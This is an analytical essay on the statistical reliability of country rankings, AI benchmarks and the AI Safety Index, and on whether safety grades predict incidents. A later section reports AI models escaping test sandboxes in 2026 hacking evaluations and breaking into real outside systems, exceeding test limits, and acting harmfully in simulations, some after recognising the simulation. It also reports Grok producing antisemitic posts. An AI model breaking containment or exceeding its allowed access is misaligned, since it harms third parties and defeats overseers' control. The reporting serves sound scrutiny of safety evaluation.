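Researchers who test rankings against growth or pandemic deaths mostly compare countries with one another. Newspapers and ministers pay more attention to which countries have risen or fallen since last year. A country's rank may change because something in the country has changed, because different people answered the survey, or because the publisher altered the formula.

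### How a country can move without changing

India fell in two successive editions of the Global Competitiveness Index, for different reasons. Its published rank dropped 18 places, from 40th of 137 economies in the 2017–2018 edition to 58th of 140 in the 2018 edition, for which the World Economic Forum had rebuilt its method. When the Forum recalculated the earlier ranking with the new method, India came 63rd, so on a like-for-like basis it had risen five places, the largest gain in the G20 group of big economies. Rwanda's published rank dropped from 58th to 108th between the same two editions.

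In 2019 the method stayed the same and India fell another ten places, to 68th, although its score dropped by less than one point out of 100. The Forum explained that several countries ranked below India had improved faster. Scores in that edition ranged from about 35 for Chad to about 85 for Singapore, so the average gap between consecutive countries in the ranking was a little over a third of a point, and it was smaller in the crowded middle of the table.

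The Corruption Perceptions Index has the same problem more severely, because Transparency International publishes whole-number scores and many countries tie. Mexico's score rose from 28 to 29 in 2019, which moved it past every country still on 28 and up eight places. The president's supporters treated this as proof that the government was serious about corruption. In the 2025 edition, Pakistan also gained a point but went from 135th of 180 countries to 136th of 182. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, covered the result as good news. Transparency International warns that ranks can change just because the number of countries has changed, and considers the score more important.

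Surveys add errors of their own. The Forum surveys about a hundred executives in each economy. If their answers typically differ from the national average by 1.5 points on the 1-to-7 scale (an assumed figure), that average has a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, or 5 points on the 0-to-100 scale. Averaging 47 survey questions would remove most of this error if each question had its own sample, but the same executives answer many of the questions, so one unusually gloomy group can lower many indicators at once.

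### Margins of error for published ranks

Publishers rarely print a margin of error beside a rank. Høyland, Moene and Willumsen (2009), in *The Tyranny of International Index Rankings*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2012, estimated one for each country in three well-known rankings: the World Bank's Doing Business, the United Nations' Human Development Index, and the ratings of political freedom by Freedom House, an American organisation. They treated a country's true performance as something nobody can observe, and each indicator as an imperfect signal of it:

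indicator = a + b × true performance + error

Both a and b differ between indicators, and b shows how well an indicator separates good performers from bad ones. If every indicator put the countries in the same order, there would be no error and the ranking would be exact. The more a country's indicators disagree, the less certain its place is. The researchers estimated b from the data instead of assuming that all indicators were equally informative. They also let related indicators, such as literacy and school enrolment, share part of their error, so that agreement between them did not count as independent confirmation. They then simulated many possible rankings and recorded the range of places each country occupied in 95 per cent of them.

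For Doing Business, the ranges were very wide. The World Bank had praised three governments for aiming at a high rank and making progress towards it:

| Country | Rank the World Bank reported | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 18th | 14th to 60th |
| Saudi Arabia | 23rd | 18th to 74th |
| Mauritius | 27th | 21st to 86th |

Singapore, New Zealand, the United States and Hong Kong almost certainly belonged in the top ten, and the worst performers were also easy to identify. More than 100 countries in between were hardly distinguishable from one another in the data.

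The Human Development Index distinguished well among poor countries but badly among rich ones. In 2007 its top four were Iceland, Norway, Canada and Australia, but the chance that all four belonged in the top ten was less than one in three. Thirty-one countries had at least a 5 per cent chance of a top-ten place. Yet the re-estimated order matched the official one almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.995. The United Nations' order was a reasonable best guess, but it was presented with far too much confidence. In the University of Oslo's *Dubious rankings with great political significance*, Moene advises sorting countries into groups and no longer claiming that number three is clearly better than number nine.

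These margins treat disagreement between indicators as error, which is debatable. A country where registering a company takes a day and winning a lawsuit takes four years may be good at one and bad at the other, with both measured correctly. In that case, a wide margin shows how much the country's rank depends on which indicators the reader cares about, just as it depends on the weights.

Høyland and colleagues also concluded that the three countries' climbs "cannot be significant", which goes further than their results allow. Their ranges describe uncertainty about a country's level in one year. Much of that uncertainty comes from features of the country that stay the same, so it cancels out when the country is compared with its own past. The World Bank placed Georgia 112th two years before it came 18th, and a climb that large is hard to explain as noise, though it doesn't establish whether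 Georgian firms benefited.

### Yearly changes in corruption scores

Transparency International tests whether changes in its scores are statistically significant, meaning too consistent to dismiss as chance. It counts a change as significant only if most of the country's sources reflect it. From 2018 to 2019, two of 180 countries had significant changes, according to a comment by a member of the index's advisory group on the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Small Year-to-Year Changes in CPI Scores Are Meaningless* (2020). Angola gained seven points and Nicaragua lost three. Canada's larger fall of four points was not significant, and neither was Mexico's celebrated gain.

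That is about 1 per cent of countries. Transparency International nevertheless emphasised in its press release that Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had all scored lower than the year before, under a headline about stagnating efforts in the G7. For Canada, one had to go back to 2015 to find a significant change. The American score did not differ significantly from its score in any year since 2012.

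Matthew Stephenson, the Harvard law professor who runs the Global Anticorruption Blog, adds that even a statistically significant change may mean little. If nothing had changed in any of the 180 countries, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would still flag about nine. News coverage can also push a score the wrong way. Brazil lost two points in the 2018 edition. In *A Reminder* (2019), Stephenson suggests that, if the fall was real, prosecutors may have caused it by exposing corruption from years when Brazil's score was higher.

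But a lack of significant change doesn't show that nothing has improved. Transparency International announced in its headline for 2018 that anti-corruption efforts had "stalled" in most countries. Stephenson objected that noisy data can hide real progress, that reforms take years to work, and that telling reformers they have failed makes people more cynical. One campaigner replied that an advocacy group cannot win attention with a press release full of qualifications. Stephenson answered that long-term trends and comparisons between countries provide enough material for a good story.

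Long-term trends are much easier to detect. Transparency International's *CPI 2024* counted 32 countries with significantly better scores than in 2012 and 47 with significantly worse ones. A year later the figures were 31 and 50, with no significant change in the other 100, so about 45 per cent of countries had changed. The error in comparing two scores is roughly the same whether they are one year or thirteen years apart, but real changes add up over time. If a country improves by one point a year, the change is too small to detect after the first year but clear after thirteen.

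### Growth does not last either

Growth would be hard to forecast even from an index with no measurement error, because growth is erratic. In *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (1993), Easterly, Kremer and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 between countries' growth rates in one decade and the next. The features that economists use to explain growth, such as education and political stability, were far more persistent, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9, so they cannot easily explain large changes in growth. Much of the variation in growth came from shocks, especially changes in the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), by Pritchett and Summers, extended the comparison to 2010 and found correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

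These correlations imply a rough limit on what a slow-moving index can achieve. Suppose that a country's growth has two parts:

growth in a decade = long-run tendency + luck in that decade

If luck in one decade is unrelated to luck in the next, the correlation between growth in the two decades equals the share of the variation in growth that comes from long-run tendencies. At a correlation of 0.3, an index that measured those tendencies perfectly would explain 30 per cent of the variation, and at 0.1 it would explain 10 per cent. The ten-year equation in the Atlas of Economic Complexity, which includes present income and both rankings, explained about 24 per cent. By this standard it did rather well, and the remaining variation may be mostly luck that no index could predict.

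The limit isn't strict. If booms tend to end in slumps, luck in one decade is negatively related to luck in the next, and the correlation understates how much long-run tendencies matter. A forecaster can also use facts that change, such as present income. But an investor cannot use a competitiveness score that barely changes over ten years to predict which of those years will be good.

Weak persistence also means that exceptional growth usually fades, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If the spread of growth rates stays about the same, the best guess from past growth alone is:

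expected growth = average + correlation × (past growth − average)

Suppose a country grew by 5 per cent a year per head over a decade while the average was 2 per cent. If the correlation between one decade's growth and the next is 0.3, its expected growth in the next decade is 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.9 per cent. Pritchett and Summers used this reasoning against forecasts that China and India would keep growing at their recent pace. Both countries kept growing much faster than average, though China slowed from over 7 per cent in 2014 to about 5 per cent in 2024. Fast growers as a group regress towards the mean, but some will be exceptions.

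The same reasoning applies to a climb in a ranking. The countries that rise most in any year are more likely than others to have had a lucky survey sample, and that luck is unlikely to repeat. Many will also have just had a boom, since Kordalska and Olczyk found that past growth helps predict the competitiveness score in most countries. An investor who moves money into this year's biggest climbers should therefore expect fairly ordinary growth from them and expect some to slip back in the next edition.

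### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

The AI Safety Index covers far fewer companies than these rankings cover countries, but its lower half is just as crowded. When the summer 2026 edition came out, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The changes look rather different in the scores. The table combines the summer 2026 scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

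| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (1st) | 2.67 (1st) | 2.66 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (2nd) | 2.31 (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (3rd) | 2.08 (3rd) | 2.01 (3rd) |
| Meta | 1.06 (5th) | 1.10 (6th) | 1.32 (4th) |
| Z.ai | 0.62 (6th) | 1.12 (5th) | 0.88 (5th) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 (8th) | 0.87 (6th) |
| xAI | 1.23 (4th) | 1.17 (4th) | 0.65 (7th) |
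| DeepSeek | 0.37 (7th) | 1.02 (7th) | 0.47 (8th) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 (9th) |

In winter 2025, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, and Meta was 0.07 behind xAI. Meta then gained 0.22 points and came fourth, but it would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because all the companies around it had fallen. Alibaba Cloud rose two places even though its score went down. xAI's fall in rank does reflect a lower score, since it lost 0.52 points and would have come fifth if its score had stayed the same.

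Several things changed between the two editions besides the companies. The two new indicators, both in the current harms domain, cannot explain Meta's rise, because Meta's grade in that domain fell from D+ to D−. They also explain little of xAI's decline, because its grade there was already an F, which in this index covers averages up to at least 0.65. Even a drop from 0.65 to zero would have lowered xAI's overall score by only about 0.1.

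The survey may matter more. xAI answered it in winter but not in summer, while Meta did the reverse. Answering counts towards the information sharing grade, which fell from C to D for xAI and rose from D− to D+ for Meta. The answers also serve as evidence in other domains. Sixteen of the 35 questions concern whistleblowing policies, as do three of the four indicators in governance, where xAI fell from D to F and Meta rose from D to D+. Going by the letter grades, information sharing and governance account for roughly two thirds of both xAI's fall and Meta's rise. Some of this movement could therefore reflect which companies answered the survey. It could also be real, since a company that stops answering questions about how staff can report dangers may have become less careful in other ways.

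The survey cannot be the whole explanation. Z.ai answered it both times and DeepSeek neither time, yet both also fell from D to F in governance, and Alibaba Cloud fell from D+ to D−. Four companies in three different situations all received lower grades in the same domain within about seven months. Their governance may have become worse, but the reviewers may also have become stricter. Two of the eight reviewers had left the panel and one had joined. According to the Future of Life Institute, the governance grades of the weaker companies depended largely on missing evidence, and the reviewers disagreed about how to treat it. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Replacing a reviewer could therefore change a company's grade even if its governance stayed the same.

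#### What the missing grades would show

The Institute does not publish individual reviewers' grades, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error for these scores. But one reviewer's grade in one domain could reverse the closest result, in which Z.ai placed fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. If four reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises Alibaba Cloud from D to D+, its domain average rises by 0.3/4 = 0.075 and its overall score by a sixth of that, or 0.0125, which is more than the reported gap of 0.01.

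Larger changes require an assumption about how much the reviewers disagree. Suppose five of them grade each domain, and their grades typically differ from the average by 0.7 points, the distance from a C to a D+. The standard error, or typical size of the chance error, would then be:

- 0.7/√5 = 0.31 for a domain score
- 0.31/√6 = 0.13 for an overall score, which averages six domains
- 0.13 × √2 = 0.18 for the change between two editions

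Changes smaller than about 0.35 could then easily be due to chance. Meta's gain of 0.22 would fall within that margin, while the losses of xAI (0.52) and DeepSeek (0.55) would not. The real margin could be wider, because the errors of a reviewer who is harsh in every domain don't cancel out. It could also be narrower, because six reviewers served on both panels and their habits would affect both scores equally.

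The Institute could resolve most of this without naming any reviewers by publishing either the spread of grades in each domain or the average change among the six reviewers who graded both editions. Until then, the safest reading is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind form a clear leading group. They have kept the same order through three editions, and third place has led fourth by at least half a point each time. Individual changes below that group deserve little trust. DeepSeek's score, for example, nearly tripled in the second half of 2025 and then more than halved within months.

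Letter grades can also make tiny changes look important. In the Institute's table, OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score dropped by 0.03 points, but the same score is a C+ elsewhere in the report.

### Why combined benchmarks are unstable

AI models also change places when developers release new competitors. Rankings that combine many tests, or benchmarks, can be very sensitive to these new models. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Zhang and Hardt compare a combined benchmark to an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no voting system based on voters' rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two candidates should not depend on who else is running.

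A benchmark that averages ranks can break this condition. In an invented example, model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. Two weaker models, C and D, then join. Both do worse than A and B on the two tasks A won, but on the third they rank below B and above A. A's average rank goes from 1.33 to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B overtakes A.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
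| A, before C and D join | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, before C and D join | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, after C and D join | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B, after C and D join | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

B is now ahead of A, although neither model has changed and neither newcomer comes close to winning. This reversal is possible only when some tasks rank A and B in different orders, and a benchmark that covers diverse abilities will have many such tasks.

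Zhang and Hardt measured this trade-off in eleven benchmarks that combine ranks and seven that average scores. The more the models' order differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking moved in response to changes that should not matter. When a benchmark averages scores, adding a model doesn't reorder the others, provided the benchmark doesn't rescale its scores to the best and worst entrants. But if a task becomes harder in a way that brings the models' scores closer together, it has less influence on the average, and the overall order can change even though every model keeps its place on that task.

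For anyone who wants one number for general ability or safety, a broad benchmark comes closer to measuring what they want, but its ranking depends more on arbitrary details. A benchmark with very similar tasks gives a stable ranking but measures something narrow.

### The same model in a different set-up

A safety score can also change when the model and the test questions stay the same. Companies usually run a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that breaks up tasks, gives the model its instructions and combines its answers. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras tested whether the safety scores a model gets without a scaffold still hold when it runs inside one.

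The main experiment tested the February 2026 versions of six leading models and collected 60,112 scored answers. Gringras publicly registered the design before running it. The questions came from four sets of safety tests, on social bias, truthfulness, refusal of harmless requests, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Each model answered directly and inside three scaffolds. One made the model alternate between reasoning and acting, another used several agents, and the third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, gave them to separate copies of the model and merged the results.

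On average, the first two scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as no real difference. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14 questions.

The form of the questions seems to explain much of this. Many were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question up, so the copies that did the work were in effect answering an open question. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 contained options at the start, but no more than five still had them at any given position among those copies.

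In a further experiment with 4,400 answers, removing the answer options from the same questions raised the share of safe answers by 19.6 points for sycophancy and 4.8 points for bias. On a test of general knowledge, it lowered scores by 9.2 points. Gringras extracted the chosen option to score the multiple-choice answers, but used another AI model to judge the open answers. The gaps therefore include the effect of the scoring method and do not show that a model becomes safer when it has no options to choose from.

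The averages also hid large differences between models. Under map-reduce, the share of safe answers on the sycophancy test fell 16.8 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and rose 18.8 points for Meta's Llama 4. The gap between them shifted by 35.6 points although neither model had changed, which is enough to reorder many rankings.

To judge whether one combined safety score could still be useful, Gringras estimated its reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between models that would reappear with other tests and set-ups. At 1, the ranking would always stay the same, and at 0 it would be pure noise. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95 per cent range from 0 to 0.88. Six models and four sets of tests are too few to show whether a combined score is worthless or very good. Gringras also used Claude Opus 4.6 to build most of the testing software. The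 map-reduce result held without that model, but it would be better if another team repeated the work with different tools.

The shifts that Gringras found are noise in a ranking of models, because they depend on a choice the tester happened to make. But they are useful information to a company that runs its models through map-reduce, since its customers will get the answers the whole system produces. Such a company would learn more from testing its own set-up than from a ranking of models tested on their own.

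## Do AI safety scorecards predict incidents?

No published study appears to have tested whether the AI Safety Index, or any other scorecard of AI developers, predicts incidents. Researchers have tested other safety ratings this way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, cites a 2011 study in which Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund compared cars' side-impact crash-test ratings with deaths on American roads. Drivers of cars with the top rating were about 70 per cent less likely to die in a driver-side crash than drivers of cars with the bottom rating.

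Teoh and Lund had years of accident records, but the AI Safety Index dates from November 2024, and its latest edition covers nine companies. The record so far contains only a few serious events, so anyone can compare them with the grades by hand.

### The break-ins of 2026

Starting in July 2026, four of the nine companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. Developers run such tests before release, with some safeguards switched off, to learn what a model could do if misused. They try to confine the model to an isolated set of computers, called a sandbox, but in these cases the models reached the internet and attacked real targets. These events count as incidents because they caused harm outside the test.

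OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models escaped by exploiting unknown flaws in software on OpenAI's network, then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models reached the internet on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had linked the intrusion to its own tests. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

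That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. An outside testing firm, Irregular, had left internet access open by mistake, so the models had not needed to break out. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

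Meta followed with its disclosure on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes that case, like Anthropic's, to a configuration error. Google was the last to disclose, in September. The table lists these events alongside the summer 2026 grades.

| Company | Grade | Score | When the break-ins happened | When the company disclosed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
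| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | January, and April to July | 30 July (three), September (one) |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | July | 21 July |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | By late July | September |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | By late July | 5 August |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | None known | |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | None known | |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | None known | |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | None known | |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | None known | |

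### One chance in 126

The four companies with known break-ins are exactly the four with the highest scores. The number of ways to choose four companies out of nine is:

(9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 126

Only one of those choices is the top four. If break-ins had nothing to do with grades, this pattern would arise by chance once in 126 times, or 0.8 per cent of the time. That is statistically significant by the usual standards, and readers of the index would hope for the opposite result.

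The figure is less impressive than it looks. Nobody predicted the pattern beforehand, and people would have found it just as striking if the bottom four companies had been the ones broken into. Allowing for both possibilities doubles the probability to 1 in 63. The calculation also assumes that the other five companies had no break-ins. News coverage names only the four, but a company with an undetected break-in would look the same as one with none.

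The choice of edition matters more. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the summer grades on 3 June 2026. At least two of Anthropic's four incidents had happened by then, although nobody knew about them. The grades that could have forecast those incidents are from the winter 2025 edition, which ranked xAI fourth and Meta sixth of eight companies. In that edition, the four companies with break-ins held places 1, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 12. Of the 70 ways to choose four companies from eight, four have a total of 12 or less, so a pattern at least this strong would arise by chance about once in 18 times. Matching incidents to grades by disclosure date makes the evidence look seven times stronger than using the grades in force when the first incidents happened.

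The calculation also wrongly treats the four companies as independent draws. NPR (2026) reported that Irregular had set up the faulty tests for both Anthropic and Meta. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular considers the breaches at all four companies a single issue and told them about it in late July. But OpenAI had already disclosed the Hugging Face attack and blamed it on flaws in its own network, so Irregular may have meant a different OpenAI test. Either way, one mistake by one supplier accounts for most of the list, so the coincidence to explain is that Irregular's affected customers were the companies with the best grades.

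That is not much of a coincidence. The index gives credit for having outsiders test a model before release, and the Institute singled out OpenAI for "strong external testing". Hiring a testing firm also exposes a developer to that firm's mistakes.

### What has to happen before anyone counts an incident

Even without a shared supplier, a list of known incidents would be a poor measure of how safely companies behave. The number that the public hears about depends on four things:

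known incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share detected × share disclosed

Good safety practices should reduce the second term. But companies that have them may also have more exposure, look harder for incidents and publish more of what they find, all of which would increase the total.

Suppose company A runs 100,000 hacking tests and its models break into an outside system once in every 25,000. It finds and publishes all four incidents. Company B runs 20,000 tests, and its models break in once in every 2,500. It has eight incidents, finds two and publishes one. B's models are ten times as likely to cause harm in each test, but the public record shows four incidents for A and one for B. A similar difference in recording made the best-prepared countries look worst in early studies of COVID-19 deaths.

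Exposure in the 2026 cases came from capable models and many tests. Anthropic began testing hacking ability in February 2025 with 40 exercises and has added more since. Some of the runs that led to incidents lasted over 30 hours, and a weaker model would probably have stopped or failed much sooner. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that AI companies and security firms are reconsidering how they run the tests. Keeping the tests off the internet would reduce exposure and should make break-ins rarer, even if the models are as reckless as before.

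Detection may have mattered most in determining which incidents became known. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by the incidents it announced in July, and neither had noticed anything. Without Anthropic's search, those break-ins would probably have stayed unknown. Anthropic searched because of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI began its investigation after an alert from its own monitoring. Anthropic told Irregular about the open internet connection on 27 July, and Irregular warned its other customers at about the same time. Much of the record may therefore go back to a single alert at OpenAI. A company that was not one of Irregular's customers would have received no such warning and might never have looked for incidents.

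OpenAI's history also shows how easily even the company with the best grade for risk assessment can miss such events. In late May, its staff saw models reaching the internet without permission. In late June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the same tests, and the staff on call decided the tests could continue.

The count also depends on what qualifies as an incident. Anthropic reports four, but Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, described OpenAI and Anthropic as investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Both numbers can be right if the larger one includes minor events that affected nobody outside the companies.

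Companies that find an incident still have to decide whether to disclose it. Disclosure can bring scrutiny. In August, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, questioning the company's safeguards, containment and governance based on Meta's own announcement. Meta declined to give NPR details of what its model had done. Disclosure can also be good publicity. In Xinhua's *News Analysis* (2026), Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London remarked that a warning about a model's hacking ability "conveniently serves as an ad for it". A company with a less capable model would gain less from such an announcement.

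#### A test at equal exposure

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, nearly removed these differences by running seven models through hacking tests under its own supervision, with internet access and some safety filters off. Xinhua reports that the institute's researchers recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond the limits of the tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

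The two companies with the best grades again had the worst record. Differences in detection and disclosure cannot explain this result, because the same people tested all seven models and recorded what happened. But a more capable model can do more with the same opportunity, and if many of the 17 actions came from the same few runs, they amount to one or two events.

The result also reflects one model more than the company that developed it. Anthropic later built a simulated version of one of its own incidents and ran several models through it. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. If the figures are roughly right, though,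 the risk fell by more than half within months between models from the same developer. Anthropic's overall grade, which has hardly moved in three editions, cannot capture such differences because it covers the whole company.

The incidents also count against one of the assumptions behind the index, that a good grade for testing before release means the tests will find the next problem. The Institute praised Anthropic for solid tests of its models' tendency to scheme or misbehave, but Anthropic says that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no legitimate solution. Testing before release is surely still better than not testing.

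### Grok's scandals

The worst known failures of xAI's chatbot, Grok, happened in ordinary public use. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Adolf Hitler on X, the social network it is built into. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that this began shortly after an update that relaxed Grok's safety filters. xAI removed the posts and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. Around the turn of the year, users got Grok to turn photographs of real people, including minors, into sexualised images, and governments in several countries opened investigations.

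In this case, a company with low grades did badly, as the index's users would expect. The cause also fits the low grades, since critics argued that the decision to weaken the filters made the harm predictable. A company with a stronger safety team and a proper review before each update might have prevented it.

Whether the grades gave a warning depends on the edition. Only the first edition, from November 2024, was out when the antisemitic posts appeared. It gave xAI a D− and ranked it fifth of six companies, ahead of only Meta. That was a reasonable warning, though the field was very small. In the summer 2025 edition, published later in the same month as the posts, xAI scored 1.23 and ranked fourth. The winter edition came out late enough to reflect the scandal, but xAI's score fell only to 1.17 and it stayed fourth.

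xAI had this grade when the image scandal began. A reader who relied on the overall ranking would have considered xAI an average developer, slightly safer than Meta, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. The grade for current harms was more useful, because xAI already had an F. But anyone who remembered the previous July could have guessed that Grok was a risk without an expert panel. A fair baseline for the index therefore has to include a company's past record as well as its exposure.

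xAI's score fell sharply after the second scandal, but mostly because of governance and information sharing, so the scandal itself probably explains little of the fall.

Grok's record needs the same adjustments as the others. Most chatbots talk to one person in private, but Grok answers people in public on X, where anyone can screenshot an offensive reply and share it, so its failures are nearly certain to be detected. Companies with better grades have also had serious failures in ordinary use. The Future of Life Institute itself cites a growing number of lawsuits claiming that chatbots from OpenAI, Google and others encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. ChatGPT has far more users than Grok, so we would expect more such cases at OpenAI even if both products were equally safe. Nobody can tell which has the worse rate without knowing how many conversations each company's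 chatbot has.

The break-ins and the scandals seem to have different causes. A developer can be good at stopping its chatbot from praising Hitler and bad at containing a model during a hacking test. If the causes do differ, no single grade will predict both kinds of incident well, and the six domain grades may be more informative than their average.

### Grades that count incidents and reward reporting them

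Starting with the summer 2026 edition, the index has one indicator for major safety incidents and how companies respond to them, and another for reporting serious incidents and notifying governments. These indicators affect any comparison between grades and incidents in opposite directions.

A record of serious incidents should lower a company's grade for current harms, so the new grades will partly reflect past incidents. For example, the panel's criticism of Anthropic in the summer edition mentions a reported link between its models and a military strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The grade already takes that strike into account, so the strike can't be used as evidence that the grade predicts incidents.

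By contrast, the reporting indicator gives a better grade for information sharing to a company that finds its own incidents and describes them in detail than to one that keeps quiet. Even if both had the same number of incidents, the first would have the better grade and the longer public record. This may explain part of the match between high grades and disclosed break-ins.

It is hard to know how large the two effects are, because reviewers set their own weights within each domain. If they weighted all indicators in a domain equally, the record of incidents would make up 1/54 of the overall score (one of nine indicators in one of six domains), and the reporting of incidents would make up 1/60 (one of ten indicators in another domain). Moving from the best grade to the worst on either indicator would change the overall score by about 0.07 points. A company that had a serious incident and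 reported it very well could therefore end up with the same score as before.

Reviewers will probably react more strongly than this to events as prominent as the break-ins. The Future of Life Institute says the summer edition excludes anything after 3 June, so the next edition will be the first to cover them. If it lowers the grades of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the index will seem to have predicted the events of 2026 rather well. To avoid this, a test has to use grades from before the incidents, preferably recalculated without these two indicators.

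### Incident counts and the growth of AI use

A larger test would need more events than four companies' disclosures provide, and several databases collect them. The best known is the AI Incident Database, where human editors review reports of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm. Stanford HAI counts 233 incidents there for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The editors rely heavily on journalists, so the database over-represents prominent events covered in English.

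The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from news in many languages. It recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Some of the difference comes from wider coverage, but some comes from counting the same event more than once. The monitor has at least three entries for Meta's break-in: *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) and *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026). The last combines the break-in with an unrelated court ruling in New Mexico. Counting each entry as a separate incident would give Meta three incidents in two days.

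Dates are also unreliable. The entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, but describes events between April and July. A researcher who used the OECD's dates to select incidents after the 3 June cut-off would include all of Anthropic's, even those that happened before then.

Many entries in these databases don't help in judging developers. Stanford HAI's examples include a wave of fake websites imitating a bankrupt American fabric shop and deepfake videos that impersonated a Chinese actor to deceive his fans. Such reports rarely establish which company's model the criminals used. Sorting the rest by type and severity takes a lot of work, and researchers have begun to use language models for it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compares a model's classifications with those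 of human reviewers, but the pilot covers only ten incidents.

In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) interpret the increase from 149 incidents in 2023 to 362 in 2025 as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can make sure it is safe. They do not account for how much people use AI. Trout and colleagues divide incidents by usage to get the equivalent of deaths per mile driven, and they reach a much more favourable conclusion.

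They built two composite indices, each starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: entries on generative AI in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and one series each from OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on harmful content and banned accounts. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, messages, the amount of text processed, and business spending on AI models, which counts double. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. The ratio between them was:

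3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196

Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 per cent in two years. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation leaving out one or two of the series, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that this establishes little. The trend rests on three yearly figures, and several series have no data for 2023. The incident index mixes actual harm, accusations in court and misuse that a company prevented, so a developer that bans more accounts because it has improved its monitoring looks more dangerous. They also suspect that journalists increasingly ignore routine failures, which would make the ratio fall even if the systems were no safer. The lead author works for a company that insures AI systems, and several co-authors work for other insurers, so they have some interest in showing that the risk is manageable.

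The change in the incident rate depends heavily on what incidents are divided by. When Trout and colleagues divided entries in the AI Incident Database by business spending on AI, the ratio fell to 8.7 per cent of its 2023 level, because spending grew 25-fold while entries about doubled. Their only comparison within one company divides OpenAI's moderation reports and actions by its daily messages. From 2024 to 2025, reports and actions grew 5.1-fold and messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell only to 87.5 per cent of its 2024 level, which is hardly any improvement. This comparison covers one year instead of two, but a test of company grades would require this kind of data.

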